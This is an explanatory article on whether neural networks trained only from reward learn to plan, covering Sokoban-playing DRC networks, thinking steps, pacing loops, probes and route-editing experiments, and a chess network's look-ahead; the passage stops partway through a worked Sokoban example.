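# Can neural networks learn to plan from reward alone? Adaptive computation, model-free training and reasoning that generalises

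## What do planning, model-free training and adaptive computation mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. Planning, in the everyday sense, means working out several moves before making one. It has usually required both a model of how the environment responds to actions and a search routine, written by a programmer, that runs on the model. Experiments since 2019 suggest that some networks learn a form of planning from the score alone, with neither part built in and no human text in their training.

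In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They then tested it on 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections) where acting too quickly leads to failure. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The network initially solved none of the 200 levels, but it solved the vast majority when the experimenters held it still for a few steps at the start of each level, with the unchanged board as its input.

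The network had the same parameters in both runs and received no new information while it waited. The runs differed only in the amount of computation before the first move. Yet training had rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and had penalised it slightly for every step. It is not obvious how this reward scheme could produce a network that benefits from waiting, or how far its skill would generalise beyond the puzzles it was trained on.

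### Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and wall squares seen from above. In the version that most of these experiments use, the playable area is eight squares by eight and holds four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if that square is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes.

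The game is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner stays there, and so do two boxes side by side against a wall. Culberson, in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, calls such an arrangement an "unrecoverable configuration", meaning that no sequence of moves can bring all the boxes in it to storage squares. One push early in a level can create one, and the player may go on moving the other boxes for a long time before it matters. A player that simply takes the nearest available point will therefore lose many levels that it could have solved with a little foresight.

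Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, a formal measure of difficulty. A problem belongs to the class PSPACE if a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (like its square or cube, rather than exponentially). It is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class can also be translated into it in polynomial time. Culberson's proof uses one-way corridors and groups of boxes whose positions record symbols to construct Sokoban levels that imitate a Turing machine with a finite tape. Each level has a solution exactly when the imitated machine halts and accepts its input. A fast method for solving all Sokoban levels would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most complexity theorists suspect that no such method exists.

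That theorem concerns boards of unlimited size and does not imply that small levels are hard to solve. An eight-by-eight board with four boxes and a player allows at most about 38 million arrangements, which an ordinary computer can search exhaustively. Small levels are still a good test of a network because it has to choose each move after only a handful of passes through its layers, and testing it on new levels prevents it from relying on remembered solutions. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, released a collection with 900,000 training levels and separate test levels, sorted by difficulty. The "unfiltered" set comes straight from the level generator, while the "medium" and "hard" sets keep levels that earlier trained agents failed.

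### Learning from reward

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation at a given moment: here, where the walls, boxes, targets and player are. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent, the agent being whatever does the choosing. A *reward* is the number that follows each action. Bush and colleagues gave 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, minus 1 for pushing a box off one, and minus 0.01 for each step. A level finished in 30 moves, with no box ever leaving its target, comes to 13.7 points. (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report a steeper charge of 0.1 per step, which makes dawdling more expensive.)

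Training maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards after a *discount factor* γ has shrunk the later ones:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ at 0.97, the value Bush and colleagues used, a 10-point bonus is worth about 4 points now if it is 30 steps away and about half a point if it is 100 steps away. Discounting therefore favours quick gains, but not enough to explain the corridor failures. The bonus for finishing is worth more than the single point for the near box unless the finish is more than about 75 steps away, and the network could have collected the box's point later anyway. The network made the mistake because it had not computed enough to avoid it.

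A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each action. A *value function* estimates the return to expect if the agent carries on with its present policy. In the networks discussed here both are outputs of the same network, and training adjusts them together. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the parameters θ so that the expected return rises. Guez and colleagues give the update in this form:

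(gₜ − v(hₜ)) ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history of observations, aₜ the action taken, π the policy, v the value estimate, and gₜ an estimate of the return that actually followed. If gₜ is higher than v, the bracket is positive and the update makes that action more likely in that situation; if gₜ is lower, the action becomes less likely. The formula has no term for plans, so training strengthens or weakens the network's internal computations only through the moves they lead to. This raises a doubt about the whole approach, because reward for finished tasks may not teach steps that a network can recombine.

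Training of this sort is *model-free*: it adjusts a policy or value estimate from reward, without being given a model of the environment or fitting one separately. It is usually contrasted with MuZero, an agent that learns a model and then runs Monte Carlo tree search on it, a hand-written procedure that explores many possible continuations branch by branch and favours those that look best. Designs differ in how much they leave to learning. AlphaZero, the board-game program, is given both the rules of the game and a search procedure. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent learn both the model and how to search it. The network from the corridor experiment, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), leaves the most to learning, as it has neither a separate model nor a search routine.

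A built-in model helps, at least early in training. Chung and colleagues report that after 20 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker, which uses a learned model, solved 88% of levels, while the DRC, which has no built-in model, solved 80%. No other method they compared exceeded 21%. By 50 million frames, Thinker solved 95% and the DRC 93%.

"Model-free" describes how a network is trained and does not specify what the trained network contains. Parameters that began as random numbers may come to encode predictions about where boxes will go, if such predictions help to earn reward. A network trained from reward alone can also have useful structure built in before training. The DRC's layers are convolutional, so each patch of the network's memory corresponds to a patch of the board, which helps considerably on a grid puzzle.

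### What counts as planning

Guez and colleagues preferred to judge planning by behaviour. They looked for an agent that handles a huge variety of layouts, learns from relatively little data, and performs better with more computation time. Many textbook definitions instead require explicit deliberation with a model, so a model-free agent cannot plan by definition. Guez and colleagues found this unsatisfactory, and questioned whether a definition should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

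Behaviour leaves room for other explanations, though. Extra time might help a network merely because information needs several passes to travel from one side of the board to the other, after which some well-tuned rule of thumb takes over. Bush and colleagues therefore proposed a test that looks inside. A plan, for them, is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

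1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. those plans influence what it does.

This definition keeps most of the older one but doesn't require an explicit model, since the agent may predict consequences by any means. The last condition, that the plan influences behaviour, matters because an observer might read a future route out of a network's internal activity even though the network never used it. To show influence, one has to alter the plan inside the network and see the behaviour change to match.

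Evaluation is harder to define. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish holding a plan from *search*, which they define as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. A network could hold a single plan and keep repairing it without considering any others. Bush and colleagues would take the repair of a bad route as evidence of evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for competing plans with values attached, found none, and concluded with low confidence that their network does not search. The two groups studied very similar networks, so part of their disagreement is about what should count as evaluation.

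*Decision-time planning*, the broader notion, means choosing the present action by forming possible future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. The agent doesn't have to explicitly compare complete plans. This definition excludes "background planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy and may then act without forethought.

### Fixed, variable and adaptive compute

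An ordinary feedforward network uses *fixed compute*, meaning it does the same amount of work on easy and hard inputs. It passes each input once through a set stack of layers and gives an answer.

A *recurrent* network applies the same layers repeatedly and carries an internal state from one pass to the next. One pass within a single step of the game is a *tick*. The DRC in the corridor experiment has three layers and runs them for three ticks before each move, so that if iₜ is the encoded board and s the internal state,

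sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

where f stands for one pass through all three layers. Every move therefore has nine layers' worth of sequential computation behind it. The state also persists to the next move, which means that a calculation left unfinished at one step can continue at the following one. In a *thinking step* the network computes before acting while the board stays as it is. Five of them give this network fifteen extra ticks.

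Because f is the same function at every tick, the network can run for more ticks without adding parameters. A design that allows this has *variable compute* if someone outside the network sets the number of ticks. In *adaptive compute*, the network determines how many ticks it runs for each input, so it needs a *halting rule*, a learned or fixed criterion for when to stop and answer.

Much of the evidence about planning from reward concerns only variable compute. When Guez and colleagues made their networks take up to ten idle steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, the networks solved about 5% more of them, and Taufeeque and colleagues report a gain of 4.7% from six steps. In both cases the experimenters chose the number of steps and applied it to easy and hard levels alike. The results show that a network can use extra time, but they don't show that it can recognise when a level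 needs it. A network might well have the first ability without the second.

One case falls between fixed and adaptive computation. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes "paces": before touching any box, it walks in a small loop and returns to where it started, incurring a penalty for each step. Most of these loops begin within the first five steps of a level, and forcing six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. The number of ticks per move never changes, so the architecture is not adaptive in the strict sense, but the policy can get more computation by making extra moves. Some other designs give the policy a *thought action* for this purpose, which changes only the agent's internal state.

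### Starting without language

Language models trained with reward plainly reason. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, which catches and corrects its own mistakes in its written reasoning. Far stronger examples now exist. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day in November 2026. The conjecture, that VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the 1970s.

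Such models already have a *language prior* when training on rewards begins. This is the knowledge and habits of reasoning that a network gains from pretraining on human text. A language model that is given an explanation of Sokoban in English already has some notion of a corner, and probably knows the advice to work backwards from the goal. The DRC had to learn anything equivalent from rewards for pushing boxes. The success of language models therefore does not settle what a network can learn from reward without a language prior.

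The answer depends partly on how a network performs outside its training levels. *Horizon generalisation* is success on tasks that need more steps than any task seen in training, such as solving a 100-move level after training only on levels of up to 40 moves. *Compositional generalisation* is solving new combinations of steps or skills that were learned in other combinations. Suppose some training levels require clearing a box out of a doorway and others require steering a box around a bend, but none requires both. A new level that requires both would test compositional generalisation, even if its solution is short. A very long corridor may require only the same familiar push, repeated many times, so a network can do well on long levels and still be unable to combine skills in new ways.

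## Do networks trained only on reward behave as if they plan?

Before 2019, researchers who wanted a network to learn planning from reward usually gave it the outline of a planning algorithm and left training to fill in the details. The value iteration network (VIN) is a simple example. Value iteration is a textbook method that assigns a value to every position and repeatedly updates it from the best neighbouring position, so that value spreads outward from the goal. On a grid, a convolution can do this, because it computes each square's new number from the squares around it and uses the same weights everywhere. The VIN repeats two steps:

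Qₐ ← Wₐ ∗ [R, V]

V ← maxₐ Qₐ

R is a map of rewards that the network estimates from the image, V is the map of values, ∗ is convolution, and Wₐ holds the learned weights for action a. The programmer wrote the loop, and training sets only the weights.

Other designs copy different planning algorithms. TreeQN and the closely related ATreeC compress the observation into a vector and use learned functions to predict the vector that would follow each action. They repeat this to build a tree two or three actions deep, then pass values back up it. MCTSnets keep the loop of Monte Carlo tree search but learn where to search and how to combine the results. Imagination-augmented agents (I2A) run a learned model forward and feed the predicted futures to the policy.

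Guez and colleagues removed all of this and kept only convolutions and recurrent memory, which are standard parts of networks for images and sequences. They asked whether ordinary model-free training would produce a planning procedure by itself.

### Inside the DRC

The DRC receives a Sokoban level as an image of 80 by 80 pixels. An *encoder* of two convolutional layers reduces it to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, one for each square of the board including the outer wall, with 32 numbers per cell. This grid goes to a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent layer that holds a memory and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh at each pass:

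new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid, and convolutions compute the gates and the candidate values. The update at each square depends on the three-by-three patch around it in three inputs: the encoded board, the layer's own previous output and the output of the layer below.

The layers have different weights and run in order at each tick. The top layer's output also feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. A three-by-three patch carries information only one square at a time, so each layer also receives the average and maximum of its previous output over the whole board. This lets information from one corner reach the opposite corner within a tick. When Guez and colleagues removed this shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

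After the third tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded board and passes the result through a layer of 256 units. A policy head then gives a probability for each move, and a value head gives the expected return. This network is usually called DRC(3,3), for three layers and three ticks.

The training method was IMPALA, a distributed form of the policy-gradient update. Two hundred copies of the agent played and sent their experience to a central learner. The copies acted on slightly outdated parameters, so a correction called V-trace reweighted each move by how likely the current policy would have been to choose it. The learner traced the effect of its parameters back through 20 moves at a time. A reward that arrived after those moves could affect the update only through the value estimate, which predicted the reward from the rest of the level.

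### Solve rates, scarce levels and extra boxes

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with networks that have built-in planners and with generic networks, using levels that none of the networks had trained on. The table shows the percentage of unfiltered test levels that each network solved after 20 million and 1 billion training steps.

| Network | What its design contributes | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
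|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | grid-shaped recurrent memory | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | many feedforward layers, no memory | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | fewer feedforward layers, no memory | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | learned model, 15-step imagined futures | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM | recurrent memory without a grid | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | learned search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | value iteration | 12 | 56 |

(An MCTSnet had earlier solved 84% of such levels, but it learned by imitating an expert.)

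Built-in planning can still help when it suits the task. On a simpler task, finding a way through a 32-by-32 grid of obstacles, the VIN solved 80% of layouts after 1 million steps, while the DRC solved 30%. The DRC overtook it only later, solving 99% to the VIN's 97%. Value iteration over squares fits this task well but fits Sokoban badly, because in Sokoban the value of standing on a square depends on where all the boxes are.

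The ResNet's result matters more for the question of planning. A ResNet is a deep feedforward network with shortcut connections between its layers, and it keeps no memory from one move to the next. It still solved 96% of the unfiltered levels, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a network deliberates for any length of time. The LSTM is recurrent, but its memory had no spatial layout and it did worse than either feedforward network, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the DRC's success.

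A planner should also need fewer examples, since it can work out a new layout instead of recalling a similar one. Guez and colleagues trained DRCs on 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. A smaller DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick, did 33.5 points worse. The larger network generalised better even though it had more parameters to memorise with. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on their training levels. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a small collection may lack the easy levels that, in a large collection, lead gradually to harder ones.

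They also tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven. At seven boxes the DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and still solved more than 90% of levels, while the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5 points. I2A's reported loss in the same test was 34%. This is good evidence against memorisation of layouts, though a rule that treats each box separately might also work with a few more boxes.

The remaining test gave the networks idle steps as extra thinking time. The DRC gained about 5% on medium levels, but the plain LSTM, which is also recurrent, did not improve. So recurrent networks do not automatically benefit from running longer, and the DRC's training must have produced a computation that was still useful when continued.

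### How thinking time helps

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) of 1.29 million parameters, trained for 2 billion steps. (Guez and colleagues had reported about 2 million parameters, but they confirmed to the replicators that the networks were of comparable size and that some of the printed counts were typos.) The replication also included a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters as the DRC. On the easier, unfiltered levels, the DRC solved 99.3% and the ResNet 97.9%. The gap was much larger on medium levels, where the DRC solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

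Using a linear readout of the DRC's internal activity, Taufeeque and colleagues could also predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a training level is 30 steps long. Such long forecasts do not require recurrence, since a similar readout from the ResNet was about 80% accurate at the same distance. The ResNet computed its forecast from scratch at each move, whereas the DRC's forecast became longer and more accurate as the network continued to run.

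Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of waiting as the difference in success between eight thinking steps and none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and it grew a little more until about 200 million. It then stayed stable on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, even as the network's overall success continued to rise. They tentatively suggest that the network became better at recognising when a medium level needed thought, so forcing it to wait helped less.

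Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. In levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking time. With thinking time, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. This suggests that waiting helped because the network gave up some early points and avoided blocking the level, as in the corridor experiment.

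More thinking time did not always help. Success on medium levels dipped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the network solved one larger level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more. The number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to the work that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on it.

### Pacing

The network also gets extra time without an experimenter's help, by sometimes walking in small loops before touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues examined this behaviour most closely, collecting 13,702 loops on medium levels. A loop might be a plain mistake, but the penalty for each step discourages such mistakes during training.

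If loops serve as thinking time, they should start when the plan is poor. On hard levels, the plan that the readout recovered at the start of a loop scored 51%, against 68% at the same step in episodes where the network was not looping. The score accounts for both missed moves and false ones. It rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere, though part of that difference could arise because a bad plan has more room to improve.

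A substitution experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) held the network still for N steps just as it was about to begin a loop of N steps. They report that 82% of the loops then disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 steps matched those the network had taken after the original loop. The loops seem to have mattered mostly because they gave the network time, not because of the movement.

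They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which the original lacked. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while they varied the penalty for standing still between 0.05 and 0.1. As the penalty for standing still fell, the network stood still in place of some of its loops, but the total number of steps it spent on loops and standing still barely changed. If the loops had been navigation errors, the network should not have replaced them with standing still when that penalty fell.

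Training keeps the habit of looping, even though the reward has no term for thinking, because a loop can prevent a larger loss than it causes. In a level that the network could finish in 30 moves, a two-step loop delays every later reward by two steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, this reduces the present value of the 10-point bonus from about 4.0 to 3.8 points. The extra step penalties and the delayed points for individual boxes bring the total loss to roughly half a point. An early push that makes the level unsolvable loses the whole 4 points, and the step penalties continue until time runs out. The loop is therefore worth taking if it raises the chance of finishing by about 10 percentage points.

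Policy-gradient training can produce this trade without representing it anywhere. When the internal plan is unfinished, a harmless step tends to lead to a higher return than an early push, so the update makes harmless steps more likely in that internal state. This works only because walking across empty floor is reversible and the DRC's memory persists from one move to the next. A ResNet has no such memory, so after walking in a circle it would repeat the computation it started with.

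Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the loops "deliberate", which is reasonable if it means that the loops occur systematically where computation is useful. The word should not suggest that the network keeps track of what it is doing, because a readout trained to detect whether the network was in a loop did poorly. Some loops also have nothing to do with planning, such as when a level has become unsolvable and the network circles, as it often does, until the time limit.

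### Other networks and another game

Most of this evidence comes from one architecture on one puzzle. Bush and colleagues tried several variations, including a DRC with one layer and nine ticks per move and another with nine layers and one tick. Both had nine layers' worth of computation before each move. With five thinking steps, the nine-layer network solved 5.3% more medium levels, but the single-layer network solved only 0.8% more, a gain small enough to be noise. The nine-layer network is an ordinary recurrent network with no extra ticks, so a network doesn't need the DRC's unusual repetition within a move to gain from waiting.

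They also trained a 24-block ResNet on Sokoban. It has no memory and cannot use thinking steps, but its forecasts of box movements improved from layer to layer until about the tenth, and its forecasts of the player's own route until about the sixteenth. The network seems to build a plan gradually within a single pass. It found a workable plan by the tenth layer in two of the four levels they illustrate.

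Bush and colleagues also studied Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts give chase. Unlike in Sokoban, a DRC(3,3) trained on this game gave little sign of representing its route for the rest of the episode, but they found information about where it would go in the next 16 steps. Its route often seemed to lead to a nearby object, such as a pill or an edible ghost, and it revised large parts of the route as the game went on. They describe these results as very preliminary, and the evidence comes only from readouts. Guez and colleagues had earlier reported good DRC scores in several other games, including five from the Atari 2600 console, but high scores in those games are not enough to distinguish planning from quick reactions.

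To test how many layers a Sokoban network needs within each move if it can carry its internal state to the next one, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026). They built pairs of networks, one with this carried state (recurrent) and one without, gave both roughly equal computation per move, and varied how they divided that computation between successive layers and parallel modules. At the smallest budget, the best recurrent network had four layers and the best non-recurrent network had eight, but the recurrent one earned more reward. At the largest budget, non-recurrent networks were still improving at 16 layers, while recurrent ones stopped improving by about four.

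The networks made only one pass through their layers per move, so any extra sequential computation had to accumulate across moves. A comparison of two recurrent networks suggests that it did. The two-layer network began a level with a less complete plan than the four-layer one, but caught up over the next few moves and performed almost identically. ConvLSTM layers contain memory components that may favour the recurrent version, but Anokhin and colleagues saw the same pattern with a simpler layer whose recurrent and non-recurrent versions differed only by a single feedback connection. They tested a limited set of designs, and deep recurrent networks may also be harder to train, which could make extra layers look less useful than they are.

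### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger network, which plays chess against an opponent. It is part of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. The researchers switched the search off and examined the policy network alone. This network is a transformer, a feedforward network whose parts exchange information through learned connections called attention. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers.

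They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks only at the first move sees a lost knight. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing so at the square where the third move lands (the rook's square in this example) typically reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The effect was much smaller at even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares. They also found an attention connection that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of puzzles, deleting that connection,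 one of about 1.5 million attention values, would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple readout from the network identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one from an untrained copy.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

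Leela is not model-free under the definition used here. Jenner and colleagues explain that this version learned by supervised training on tree searches guided by an earlier network. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the policy learned to match the share of visits the search gave each move, while the value estimate learned to predict the result of the game. The search explicitly examined future positions using the rules of chess, so every training target for the policy already contained the results of looking ahead. Leela therefore shows that a feedforward network can learn look-ahead from a planner. The DRC had no planner to copy, so it provides better evidence of what reward alone can teach, although its puzzle is much smaller.

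### What behaviour cannot settle

Leela also shows that a network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues read out each intermediate layer's top move and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead were present in these positions too. Many of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the late layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers counteracted that shift, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that the network had not looked ahead.

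The opposite error, concluding that a network plans when it doesn't, is more serious for the DRC. A network could spread a signal outward from each target, let walls and other boxes block it, push each box towards the strongest signal, and avoid pushing anything while the signal is still changing. It would never form a sequence of actions or predict the result of one. Yet it would handle new layouts and probably some extra boxes. It would do better after a few idle steps, because the signal has had time to settle, and it might well pace while it waits. With enough learned exceptions for corners and corridors, it could pass many of the behavioural tests that the DRC passes.

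Harder levels make such a rule less plausible, because the exceptions multiply, but no score rules it out.

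## Does the Sokoban network simulate moves and backtrack inside?

A network could push each box towards the strongest signal from a target without representing the route the box will take. If the DRC plans instead, its internal activity should contain the route before the moves happen, the route should improve as the network runs, and editing the route should change the moves. Bush and colleagues tested all three predictions on a DRC(3,3) that had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels.

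### Reading routes from the network

The experimenters gave every square of the board two labels: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if that doesn't happen again. The labels depend on the network's later moves, so the experimenters could fill them in only after each level had ended.

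They then tried to recover the labels with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a network's activity as input. Each layer of the DRC keeps 32 memory values for each square. If g is that list of values, the probe gives each label k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

and predicts the label with the highest score. The probe learns only the weights wₖ, 160 numbers for the five labels. It sees a single square and cannot work out a route, so it can succeed only if the network has already done most of the work. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, where the input is simply what the square contains.

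Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The probes were therefore scored with macro F1, which scores each label separately, counting both misses and false alarms, and averages the five scores equally. A perfect probe scores 1. Probes on the network's final layer scored about 0.85 for the player's steps and 0.87 for the box pushes, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 for probes on the raw board. Giving the probes a three-by-three patch of squares roughly doubled the raw-board scores but raised the network's only to 0.90 and 0.94. Most of the information about a square is therefore stored at that square's own position in the network's memory.

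The plan seems to be a map of arrows rather than a timed list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained larger probes to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The map shows which way a box will leave a square, but not always which box the player will push first.

The arrows drawn on the board usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. They grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In some levels the network first routed two boxes to the same target and then rerouted one of them. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it took the shortcut in some levels and kept to the longer route in others. It also drew routes on boards with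 no player, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. These are selected examples on handmade levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often.

To measure the improvement, Bush and colleagues kept the network from moving for five steps in 1,000 levels and read out its map after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the map predicted the moves that followed increasingly well. This doesn't necessarily mean the network found better solutions, because the probe is trained to predict whatever the network later did, including its mistakes.

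The corridor levels link extra ticks to success more directly. Bush and colleagues built levels with corridors of different lengths and counted the thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length. It needed none when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the examples they drew, the route grew backwards from the far box. Once it reached the entrance, the network stopped planning to push the near box where it would be in the way. At three ticks per step, the route grew by a little more than one square per tick.

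### Editing the route

To test whether the map influences the moves, Bush and colleagues used the probe's weights in reverse. Adding wₖ to the memory at a square,

g′ = g + wₖ

pushes the network towards representing label k there.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited network takes the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box. At every step they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the player or box had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

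| Layer edited | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The clearest evidence comes from edits to the final layer, where the probe's vectors made the network push a box the long way round four times out of five and random vectors almost never did. Elsewhere, random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success with the player's route varied between sets of vectors with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the player.

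The edits could also replace thinking time. In the 200 corridor levels that the network always fails when it doesn't pause, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "the player steps in here" at the corridor's entrance. This mimics a route that has already grown back from the far end, and it let the network solve levels without waiting. The edit worked well in the second layer. A different edit, which directly encouraged the network to push the near box aside, was no better than random in the second layer but much more effective in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes in the second layer or just after it.

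The maps and the benefit from waiting also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. Copies with clearer maps gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels, and so did copies whose maps improved more during those steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation alone would be weak evidence. It is stronger evidence because the editing experiments had already shown that the maps affect the moves.

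Someone who looks for arrows may overlook a better description of what the network does. Du and Chung (2026) partly tested this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* by giving teams of AI agents a trained network and asking whether it forms plans, without access to the original results or the web. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did better at finding what probes can read than at working out how plans form or what editing them does, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The test is not fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original study and the agents' language models may have been trained on the original paper.

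### How the network draws a route

Probes show that a route is present in the network but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of the DRC(3,3) network that paces before difficult levels.

Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, which makes 96 in total. A channel is a grid with one value per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that many are readable without a probe. For example, one is active on the squares from which a box will go right, and another on those from which a box will go down. They call these *path channels* and count 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight handle the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

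Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets two routes share a square. If one box must be pushed right across a square and another must later be pushed down across it, a long-term channel stores the downward push. Once the first box has passed, the short-term channel for "right" becomes inactive and the downward push moves into the short-term channel for "down".

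The network builds these routes with *kernels*, the small grids of weights that a convolution applies at every square. Some kernels start a route by responding to the image of the board and activating a few squares leading away from a box or towards a target.

Others extend it. Writing right(x) for the activity of a "box goes right" channel at square x, and x + 1 for the next square to the right, the simplest cases are:

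forwards: right(x) → right(x + 1)

backwards: right(x + 1) → right(x)

turning: right(x) → down(x + 1)

The forward kernel extends a route from a box, while the backward kernel extends one from a target towards the box that could reach it. Turning kernels have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue in a straight line and turns mainly when necessary.

Walls and targets contribute negatively to the path channels, which stops routes from extending past them. At a wall, the activity can become strongly negative. In this version of the DRC, the output gate ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. A route that reaches a wall can raise the memory value there while the wall makes the gate negative, so the layer's output is negative. The kernels that extend routes then carry this negative value back along the route, weakening the route square by square.

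Finally, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, and the strongest usually silences the rest (*winner-takes-all*). The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so they can retain a push that is needed only later.

The network turns a route into a move by copying the box's route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Other channels extract the direction stored at the player's current square and copy it across the whole board, where the output layers can use it.

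### A blocked branch, tick by tick

In this small level, # marks a wall, the box starts on square 1 and the target is square 7. The player starts to the left of the box.

```
######
#...##
#.123#
###4##
###5##
###6##
###7##
######
```

The player has to push the box right to square 2, walk around to the square above it and push it down four times. A second push to the right would trap the box on square 3.

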